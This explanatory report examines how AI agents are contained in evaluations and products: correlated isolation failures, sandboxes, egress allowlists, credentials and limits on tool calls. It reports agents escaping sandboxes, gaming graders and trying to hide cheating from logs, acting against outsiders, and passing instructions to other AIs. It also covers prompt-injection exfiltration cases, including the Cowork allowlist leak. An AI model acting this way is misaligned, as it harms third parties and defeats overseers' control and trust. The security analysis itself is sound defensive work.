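Suppose two isolation layers each fail in 1 run in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1 run in a million. Now suppose both layers rely on a service whose failure disables them both. If the service also fails in 1 run in 1,000, containment fails in about 1 run in 1,000, which is no better than a single layer that doesn't use the service. Even if the service fails in only 1 run in 100,000, containment fails in about 1 run in 91,000, 11 times as often as it would without the shared service. A third independent layer that relied on the same service would improve this only to about 1 in 100,000. At that point, engineers would do better to remove the service than to add more layers.

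Layers can share a weakness without sharing any software. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, point out that controls are not independent if they rely on the same compromised sensor, clock or source of authority. Monitors that all page the same engineer also share a weakness, because one mistaken judgment by that engineer can make them all ineffective.

A skilled enough model can also defeat several layers at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model can defeat both the sandbox and the network control, and that otherwise it can defeat neither. The chance that both layers fail is then 1 in 1,000, the same as for either layer alone, rather than the 1 in a million it would be if they failed independently. This matters especially for tests of hacking skill, because testers run them to find out whether a model has that skill.

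The calculation also assumes that every run starts from the beginning. OpenAI's own agents shared what they found on a message board, and access gained by one was useful to others, although OpenAI writes that agents facing several independent controls would have to get past all of them simultaneously. An agent would first defeat the sandbox after about 1,000 runs on average. If the sandbox then stayed open, later runs would have only the network control to defeat, and that control would fail about nine times in the remaining 9,000 of 10,000 runs. Erasing everything between runs and keeping agents from communicating may therefore matter as much as the number of layers.

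Anthropic's procedure has an advantage here because its layers differ in kind. The written instructions still apply if a network connection is open, and a model that ignores them still has to escape the sandbox. The monitor is less independent if it relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal everything the model is doing.

### What isolation costs in evidence

A tightly isolated environment can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. If a tester on METR's platform forgets to permit a website that a strict task needs, the only sign is a failed connection during the run. Some web browsers don't start on one of the strict level's microVM systems because they try to create their own sandbox. In one benchmark on another microVM system, the most restricted network setting allowed about 35 program starts per second, versus about 410 on the open setting, because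 the system recorded each start before allowing it. The coding agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested also solved fewer tasks under strict limits.

Testers sometimes have to choose between realism and isolation. Many tests of AI research skill require a graphics processor, but none of METR's hardened systems can give a sandbox access to one. A tester can make an exception, but the part of the sandbox that uses the processor then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests compensating with measures such as blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval of actions.

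Internet access is the hardest case. Real attackers read documentation and download tools, so a model without a connection may look less dangerous than it is. AISI gave its agents internet access for this reason, and some of them used it against real people and organizations. CyberScoop reports that one model also left malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against these risks. Its own condition is that testers can reliably stop a run that goes out of scope. That would have ruled out AISI's test, in which the unsanctioned actions went on for about three days before anyone noticed.

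Stored web pages and copies of software packages are a reasonable compromise for many tests. They give an agent documentation and tools without letting it contact anyone, but they can't show what a model would do with live services or with people who answer its messages. A model may also notice that its internet is a copy, suspect a test, and behave differently.

An isolated model can still learn about its testers. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

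A sealed test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that builds a working attack on real software inside a disconnected virtual machine has shown that it can do so, but if it fails, the reason may be that the environment lacked a tool or website it needed.

### The weakest-evidence rule

Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, give a general rule for how much a test result can support. They treat a sandbox as an experiment and list 15 kinds of evidence that it may provide, such as how realistic its network is, how well it contains harm and whether others can repeat the results. A reviewer first states the claim about deployment, then identifies every kind of evidence without which the claim would collapse. The reviewer grades each of these as absent, weak, moderate or strong. If the grades are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the support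 for the claim can be no stronger than:

min(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

In one example, an agent completes many tasks on imitation websites with imitation tools, and someone concludes that it can safely use people's real accounts. The evidence is strong in two ways, because the test's records are complete and others can repeat the test. But the claim has no support, because nothing in the test shows that the limits on the agent's permissions would hold on a real account. Adding more tasks would not supply that evidence. The test could still provide good support for the narrower claim that the agent completed these tasks with these tools.

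Suppose a model fails most of the tasks in a hacking test on a sealed network, and its developer concludes that it could not break into a real company. If the simulated network is a poor imitation of a company's, the results are weak evidence for that conclusion, however many times the developer repeats the test. A developer can also overestimate the risk. A test without product safeguards can show what a model is able to do, but it is poor evidence of how often the finished product would do it. OpenAI's experiments with its Codex instructions suggest that the two can differ by a factor of 100.

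Singh and colleagues also consider what happens when something corrupts the experiment itself. Besides causing harm outside the test environment, agents can make a worthless result look good if they reach the scoring system. OpenAI's agents escaped, and had also worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. Isolation can help protect the evidence as well as the outside world, and METR explains how to take a scoring program or hidden test set off the network so that the agent can't reach it.

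The rule gives an upper limit on support and does not calculate a probability of safety. Several moderate pieces of evidence may together give less support than any one of them. For example, if a claim rests on three independent assumptions that are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades throughout would not prove a claim. They assigned the grades in their examples by judgment and ran no new experiments.

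It matters who decides which kinds of evidence a claim needs. Singh and colleagues insist that nobody may drop a required kind because its grade is inconvenient, but a developer applying this rule to its own model would itself decide which kinds are required.

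## How are agents contained in the products people use?

An agent is harder to seal off in a product than in a test, because people want it to work on the user's own files, often on the user's own computer. Anthropic has described how it contains agents in three of its products. The methods differ mainly in whose computer the agent uses and whether the user can judge what it is doing.

### claude.ai: a short-lived container

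In Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, Claude sometimes writes and runs code, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, though Claude can use outside services that the user has connected.

Users don't have to approve the code, and the only delay is the time the container takes to start. The main drawback is that the agent is less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't work on files where the user keeps them.

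A containment failure in claude.ai would mostly threaten Anthropic and its other customers, much as a failure in Lambda would threaten Amazon and its customers. Preparing for launch was therefore mostly conventional security work, such as configuring networks and checking how internal services identify one another. Anthropic's account includes no incident specific to claude.ai.

### Claude Code: a sandbox and a person

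Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers who could understand a command and who already installed software written by strangers several times a week.

Within weeks, users were showing approval fatigue, reading each request less carefully the more requests they saw. Anthropic responded by adding a process sandbox, enforced by the operating system. Commands inside it can read files and write in the project folder, but have no network access by default. Claude can run most of them without asking, because the limits apply whatever the command does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

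Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, but it has gaps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and some add-ons run with the user's full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it, and if a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier reviews the retry, or it runs without review. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks.

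### How much approvals catch

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

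Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude's actions before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed only six of the commands that testers had refused.

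The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. Testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. Low stakes are less likely to explain this drop, because the stakes were low throughout. A sandbox removes most prompts, which may help people pay attention to the rest, but the study didn't test this, and testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

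Experienced users seem to supervise Claude Code differently from new users. They let it act without asking permission about twice as often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision will work less well as commands get more complicated and people run several agents at once.

In March, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic said then that it should not replace careful human review of important systems. In August, auto mode became the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its apps. Auto mode controls whether an action runs but doesn't limit what that action can reach. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* still recommends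 running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a process sandbox.

### Trust has to come first

When someone opens a new project folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities, three of which let code run before the user had agreed, because the program processed some of the project's contents before asking.

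People often open a stranger's project to decide whether it is safe, so in these cases the harm could come before they decided. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer. More generally, it advises treating anything that comes with a project like a request from the internet, even if the files are already on the user's disk. Nothing in the project should run until the user has agreed to trust it.

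According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, may start in a read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. Codex also keeps some settings folders read-only inside projects that it can otherwise edit. Without this protection, the agent might loosen the limits on its next session by changing its own settings.

### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). It is an agent for general office work, so most of its users can't tell whether a shell command deletes temporary files or something they need. Asking them to approve the command would make them responsible for it without making them safer. Anthropic therefore wanted a fixed limit on what the agent could do, whatever the user clicked.

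The first version of Cowork ran inside a full virtual machine, using the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. The user chose a folder, and Cowork made that folder and Claude's settings folder available inside the virtual machine. The agent couldn't see any other files on the computer, and the user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. Cowork can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Any harm the agent could do was limited roughly to the chosen folder, unless the user connected other services.

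Cowork started a whole virtual machine for each session, so nobody had to judge individual commands. In one reported case, the virtual machine's isolation held, but a network filter that Anthropic had built itself failed, and data left through Anthropic's online service, which Cowork has to contact to work.

### Where the agent's loop runs

In the first version of Cowork, the agent's loop ran inside the virtual machine, along with the code the agent wrote. This had a security advantage, because no program outside the machine could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a program, which decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. A tired user or an injected instruction can influence that decision.

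With this design, Cowork stopped working completely whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop out of the machine and left code execution inside. If the machine failed, Claude could still answer the user, work with files and help find the problem, but it couldn't run shell commands until the machine recovered. Anthropic also moved out the add-on tools that users install on their own computers. These had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, tended to break when it updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the user's computer.

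Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but less so for the loop's own file access, web requests and local add-ons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, these run directly on the computer, where permission checks in the app restrict them. In the first version, the virtual machine would have limited the damage from a mistake in those checks.

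OpenAI recommends a similar split to developers, for different reasons. Its *Sandbox Agents* advises keeping the harness in trusted infrastructure so that login details, billing and audit records stay away from the code the model writes. It adds that the agent's work can then survive the loss of a sandbox, because the harness can restore it in a new one.

This differs from Anthropic's advice to put all of Claude Code inside the boundary when it works unattended, because the loop has access to different things in each case. On a company's server, it may have access to secrets that the agent's code shouldn't see. On a laptop, it has tools that can reach the user's documents, so the loop needs a boundary as well.

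In October 2026, Cowork's loop moved again. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, with the loop and code execution together in a temporary sandbox. The local version remains only for existing desktop installations. The agent must request files from the user's computer through the desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected.

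These sessions no longer stop when a virtual machine fails on the user's laptop, but more of the work happens on Anthropic's computers. This reduces privacy less than it might seem, because the text Claude reads has to go to the model even when the sandbox is local.

### OpenAI's sandboxes

On a user's computer, Codex uses the same kind of process sandbox as Claude Code, but Codex's sandbox is on by default. The agent can write only in the project folder, has no network access, and must ask before exceeding these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also gives approval fatigue as a reason for this design. Users can have a second model review approval requests, but it does not review actions that need no approval, such as routine work inside the sandbox.

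By default, Codex relies more on the sandbox, while Claude Code relies more on judging individual actions. Codex users can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals, but OpenAI's published settings for its own staff don't allow this and require approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar website.

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages, in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets needed to install software. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, unless the customer chooses otherwise, disconnects the network before the agent starts. If someone knows in advance what software the agent will need, it can be installed during setup, so the agent doesn't need a live package service like the one that failed in OpenAI's tests.

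OpenAI also sells tools that other companies use to build agents. Its Agents SDK, a software toolkit, gained sandbox support in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). With the SDK, the developer runs the harness and chooses where the sandbox runs. With the Agents API, OpenAI runs the harness. The customer can use no sandbox, one that OpenAI hosts, or their own, according to OpenAI's *Architecture*.

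Unlike Codex, the hosted sandbox allows outbound connections by default, according to OpenAI's documentation, although developers can block them or permit up to 100 named hosts. A developer used to Codex could easily assume that these connections are already blocked.

| Product | What the vendor supplies | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | The container and its isolation | Choosing which outside services to connect |
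| Claude Code | A process sandbox, permission rules and auto mode | Turning on the sandbox; isolating unattended work |
| Claude Cowork in the cloud | The sandbox, network controls and temporary credentials | Choosing folders, connected services and a network policy |
| Codex on a user's computer | A process sandbox, on by default | Deciding which projects to trust and which exceptions to allow |
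| Codex in the cloud | Containers that are offline while the agent works | Listing the software to install; deciding whether to allow internet access |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Harness software and connections to sandbox providers | Running the harness; choosing and configuring the sandbox; managing secrets |
| OpenAI Agents API, hosted sandbox | The harness and the sandbox | Restricting the network |
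| OpenAI Agents API, customer's own sandbox | The harness | Isolation, network rules, and starting and stopping the sandbox |

Customers who supply their own sandbox take on most of the security work. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells them to use isolated environments such as virtual machines, and to separate users who must not share data. Companies using Claude Code can require its built-in sandbox through central settings. To make everyone run it in a container, they need other software, because Claude Code also runs outside containers.

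### Agents that manage servers

Some companies want agents to repair the servers that run their services. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a way to do this on Kubernetes, the container-management system. The design assumes that an attacker already controls every decision the agent makes.

The design has seven layers, which cover the agent's identity, its permissions, the sandbox where its code runs, its network access, a gateway that checks tool calls, the protection of data and secrets, and monitoring. Rules on human approval and spending apply across all seven. The agent cannot access the Kubernetes controls directly. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and make the changes.

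Suppose a payment service starts producing errors. One agent reads the logs and sends a summary to a second agent, which requests a restart of the service. The gateway holds this request until an engineer approves that exact action. Kubernetes then checks the request again before a tool server carries it out. If text planted in a log caused the second agent to try to shut the service down completely, the gateway should block the request, and Kubernetes should block it if the gateway's rules were wrong.

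The amount of freedom depends on the action and on where it takes place:

| Action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify a person | Requires approval |
| Delete something | Requires approval | Requires approval | Forbidden |

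This saves people's attention for the riskier decisions, although Podala Narasimha still lists approval fatigue among the remaining risks. An engineer can also approve a permitted action that is a bad idea. The paper reports no experiments, so its claim that an attack would have to defeat several independent checks is based on analysis of the design. It proposes testing the claim by switching off the upper layers and checking whether the lower ones still prevent harm.

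Cloud companies differ in how much of this design they supply. Google's Kubernetes service includes a managed gVisor sandbox for agents, and Microsoft's can run each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine. Amazon developed Firecracker for Lambda, but its Kubernetes service has no managed sandbox of this kind, so customers must install and update their own. On all three, the customer has to set up the gateway and write its rules.

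### What a company's security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on their employees' computers to monitor programs for suspicious activity. When Cowork runs locally, this software treats the virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect what happens inside, because the boundary that contains the agent also blocks the security software. It can't monitor cloud sessions either, since those don't run on the company's computers.

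Anthropic lets administrators export records of Cowork's activity, but acknowledges that reading records afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. According to an earlier version of its documentation, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, a service that companies use to retrieve records. According to the current version, the Compliance API includes it. The customer still depends on the vendor's software to record what the vendor's agent did. AISI, by contrast, caught its agents in July 2026 through its own general security monitoring.

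The Kubernetes design may have a similar problem. Some of its monitoring works through the host's kernel, but gVisor and virtual machines handle many of a program's requests in a separate kernel, so this monitoring may miss them.

Claude Code's process sandbox is weaker than a virtual machine but should be easier to monitor, because its commands run as ordinary programs on the employee's computer. Anthropic advises companies that must monitor their computers this way to consider the difficulty of monitoring a virtual machine before they introduce Cowork.

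## Which data, credentials and networks should an agent be able to reach?

An agent can leak a user's data without leaving its sandbox, by sending the data to a destination its operator permits. Operators therefore also have to decide which data, credentials and outside services an agent can reach, and which of these it can reach at the same time.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow instructions in an attacker's text and send the attacker private data, but this theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

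Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, and then no vendor can fix it. Sometimes a single tool is enough. One GitHub connector could read public comments that anyone might have written, read private code, and publish changes.

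Filters that detect malicious instructions would be more convenient than giving up a capability, but they have a poor record. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses. Most of the defenses had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks that adapted to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human contestants competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated them all.

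### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a limit for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which concerns memory errors in browser code that handles untrustworthy input.

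Meta's rule covers more than the trifecta because it includes an agent's ability to change things. An email that tricks an agent into deleting files does harm even if no data gets out. Willison welcomed this but objected to Meta's diagram, which labeled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any system that matters counts as sensitive access, so an agent without it could make changes only where they have no serious consequences, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

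Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers still have to decide which systems matter, which he defined by the consequences for the agent's user. The agents in AISI's July test had an open internet connection but no access to the institute's other systems, and they acted against strangers. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, so the test was outside the rule's purpose. Still, a developer who only counted the rule's properties might have called the test lower risk.

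### Removing one element from a mail assistant

Meta's main example is an assistant that summarizes new mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. If it can also browse the web, it has the whole trifecta. Anyone who knows the user's address can send it text.

A developer could remove the untrusted content by limiting the assistant to mail from trusted senders and blocking browsing. The assistant could still handle messages from close colleagues, but not messages from new customers, delivery notices or anything on the web. Untrusted content could also still get through if a trusted colleague forwarded a stranger's message or lost control of an account.

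A mail assistant without access to private data can't read the inbox, so it is of little use. Withholding private data makes more sense for a separate browsing agent. In Meta's version, the browser runs in a restrictive sandbox without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request.

Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three elements to restrict without making the agent much less useful. The assistant can still read everything and draft any reply, but it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. It also has to give up live browsing, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. The user loses automatic replies to new contacts and current information from the web. Messages to trusted recipients can still leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw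 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening one of these messages could pass data to an outsider.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode removes features to reduce the risk of data leaking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it reached business customers in February 2026 and personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and disables deep research, agent mode, file downloads and most images in answers. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that an injected instruction can still distort an answer. Data may also still leave through connected apps that a company's administrators have left on. The setting does not affect network access in Codex.

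Two less drastic arrangements keep more of the assistant's usefulness:

- The assistant can do its work in phases. Meta suggests that an agent could start on the open internet without private data, and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens anything sensitive. The mail assistant could look up train times first and draft the email afterwards, but it couldn't go back to check a later train.
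- The assistant can write only to people the user has named. *Environment Steering* (2026) argues that if the user's request names the recipient, checking the recipient is enough to keep data from an attacker, whatever the message contains. "Tell Maria that Tuesday works" fits this well. "Answer this morning's mail" names nobody, so the permitted recipients would have to come from some other trusted source. The check also wouldn't stop the assistant from sending Maria something she shouldn't see.

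*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a fixed filter that examines the permissions other parts of the system propose for a task. If they include both reading the company's database and sending data outside, the filter removes the outside access. It doesn't check whether the agent will read untrusted text, and in effect treats every agent as if it will. This rule is blunt, but it is much easier to verify than a judgment about which text is trustworthy.

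### Keeping all three and checking every action

Anthropic's auto mode instead lets Claude Code keep all three elements of the "lethal trifecta" and tries to block harmful actions. Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test it with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode.

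If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the upper limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are probably not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who invents a new kind of scenario.

Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command (Willison, 2026). Claude had not followed any malicious instruction in these runs, so strictly speaking this was not prompt injection. Rehberger's result and Anthropic's can both be correct, since auto mode may resist the attacks in Anthropic's test very well and still miss others. Rehberger advises running unattended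 agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials, and Willison agrees.

### Egress control

Egress control is the set of rules on which outside destinations a sandbox may contact and what it may send them. The usual approach is to deny everything, then add an allowlist of permitted destinations. Podala Narasimha's design for agents that manage servers does this, and it lists destinations by name because the numerical addresses of outside services change. The sandboxes where code runs typically get no outside access, and a task that needs the internet requires approval and goes through a proxy that inspects the traffic.

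A proxy is a program that passes on network requests for other programs and can refuse them. A firewall has to block every other route, or programs could bypass the proxy. Davidovich and colleagues used this setup to enforce their list of 205 domains. Before each agent started, they ran automatic probes to confirm that permitted connections worked and that forbidden ones, including attempts to bypass the proxy, failed. A similar probe would probably have exposed the open connections in Irregular's test environments.

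A proxy can filter requests by more than the site they go to. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes one that also checks the path within the site and the type of request. In the paper's machine-learning tasks, sandboxes could download models from Hugging Face but not datasets. The proxy gives a reason when it refuses a request, so that programs stop at once instead of waiting for a response.

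A proxy has to decrypt encrypted requests to inspect them, so the sandbox's software must trust the proxy's certificate, the digital proof of identity used in encrypted connections. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing this certificate in several places and configuring common package managers to accept it. Beam's system can also redirect requests for software packages to internal copies, which reduces its dependence on live sites, and it logs each sandbox's requests separately. Runs were less clearly separated in OpenAI's failed test environment, where many shared one credential for the package service.

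An agent often needs more access during environment setup than while it works. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy can switch to stricter rules before the agent's first command, and the switch counts as complete only when every connection opened under the old rules has closed. Otherwise the agent might inherit a connection that the new rules forbid.

For requests that aren't on the allowlist, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking the user every time without saving the answer, because a saved approval of a legitimate request could let a later attack through. It also recommends company-wide bans that users can't override. Asking every time works only when exceptions are rare, because an allowlist that is too short will produce approval fatigue.

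### When a permitted destination is the way out

Claude Cowork's allowlist has to include Anthropic's own online service. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that this was enough to let data leak. Hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

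Anthropic concluded that each entry on its allowlist grants a capability, because permitting a destination permits every function the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the entries as places Claude could safely contact. In this case, permission to contact Anthropic included permission to upload files to any Anthropic customer's account. As in Hardy's story of the compiler, nothing checked whose authority the request relied on.

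Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes on a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token issued to that session. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

Willison reports that the default list of allowed sites in Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, included one where anyone could collect incoming data. He also reports that Salesforce's agent product trusted a domain whose registration had expired, which let researchers register it and receive customer data. A list therefore needs regular review even if nobody changes it.

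OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how the company lets an agent automatically open only exact addresses that an independent web index has already recorded. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. For other addresses, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI does not rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may forward the agent to another site, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people click through them.

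Claude's chat service similarly limits Claude to addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. In 2026, a researcher used an exception to this limit to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has removed the exception.

The table compares what these rules can and can't stop.

| What the rule checks | What it stops | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| The destination | Contact with unlisted sites | Anything that a listed site lets people send |
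| The destination, path and type of request | For example, uploads to a site permitted only for downloads | Data carried in the permitted types of request |
| The credential in the request | Sending data to another customer's account | Data sent by misusing the user's own account |
| Whether the exact address is already public | Addresses made up to carry private data | Data sent through other tools, such as email |

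Only the third rule was certain to help in the Cowork case. The second would have worked if Cowork never needed to upload files itself. CoSAI recommends treating every permitted channel as a possible way out, including the connection to the model.

### Credentials and identities

Some sandboxes give an agent a placeholder instead of the real credential, so the agent can't leak the credential and a stolen placeholder is useless. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted product that Willison describes, the agent's code gets a meaningless string where it expects a key. When the code contacts the service that the key is for, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the string with the real key.

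The agent can still use the key through the proxy to do anything the key permits, so the key needs narrow limits as well. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) proposes that each task start with a token that records who requested the work, which agent is doing it and what it may do. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one kind of action. A trusted service called a credential broker stores the long-lived secrets and issues the temporary ones.

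Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if they are stolen. A thief can use a 15-minute token for at most 15 minutes, even if nobody can cancel it, while a permanent password works until someone notices the theft and changes it. According to CoSAI, a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the attack on Hugging Face worse. Responders have to both stop a compromised agent and cancel its credentials, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel credentials it has already obtained, as OpenAI points out, and canceling a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

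OpenAI also recommends giving each agent an identity separate from its user's. If an agent logs in as an employee, no one can tell from the records which of them made a payment, and canceling the agent's access also locks out the employee. Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's login.

Anthropic has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and thinks the answer may be a mixture. Separate identities are easier to audit and restrict, but someone has to manage them, and outside services have to recognize them. The question gets harder when agents start other agents. Under CoSAI's rule, each new agent should get no more authority than the one that started it, and the request should fail if a service can't enforce the narrower limits.

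### When the request comes from the user

Limits on what an agent can reach can't depend on where an instruction came from. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user pasted in the prompt, and Claude sent out a colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A developer applying the Rule of Two might have classified that session as free of untrustworthy input because the prompt came from the user.

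Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, by keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach and blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose. With Claude Code's optional sandbox on its default settings, Claude could have read the credentials but could not have sent them unless someone approved the connection. NVIDIA recommends also blocking reads outside the project folder and giving the agent only the credentials its current task needs.

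The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. Researchers posted it in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Channels that designs overlook

If sandboxes share storage, agents that are otherwise isolated can use it to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did by leaving messages in a package service. Green, quoted by Willison, warns that personal agents could similarly pass harmful instructions from one to the next through email, Slack and shared documents.

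Memory that an agent keeps between sessions can contain secrets and instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of one user's private budget appearing in an answer to another user. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in memory will load again every time the agent starts. Persistent memory also weakens the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a session, because an agent could save a stranger's text in one session and act on it in the next. Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents the budget leak, but doesn't stop an injected instruction from being saved and reloaded.

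Files that an agent writes can take effect outside the sandbox if another program later runs or trusts them. NVIDIA advises blocking agents from changing their own configuration files, even with the user's approval, because programs outside the sandbox may act on those files. It also advises replacing sandboxes after each task or on a schedule, such as weekly, because old credentials and code from earlier projects build up in them.

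## Can limits on tools do what a sandbox cannot?

A sandbox can control which systems an agent contacts, but not what the agent may do there. In CoSAI's example, an agent with access to a booking site could therefore remove a stranger from a gym class. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox permitting outgoing email also permits ordinary-looking messages that leak data.

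Several research groups have put limits on tool calls. A tool call has a name and arguments, such as "cancel booking" and a booking number, so software can check it much more easily than a model's reasoning. These limits work only if the agent has no other way to act. A tool that runs shell commands gives it many other ways, so the limits supplement a sandbox rather than replace it.

### Keeping apps apart

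Chat assistants often load apps from several suppliers into one context, where text from one app can influence how the model uses the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each app its own process, memory and copy of the language model. A central hub chooses the apps for each request and passes messages between them. The parts that pass messages are ordinary code, so an instruction hidden in a message can't redirect them. Apps must use fixed message formats, and the user must approve data moving from one app to another.

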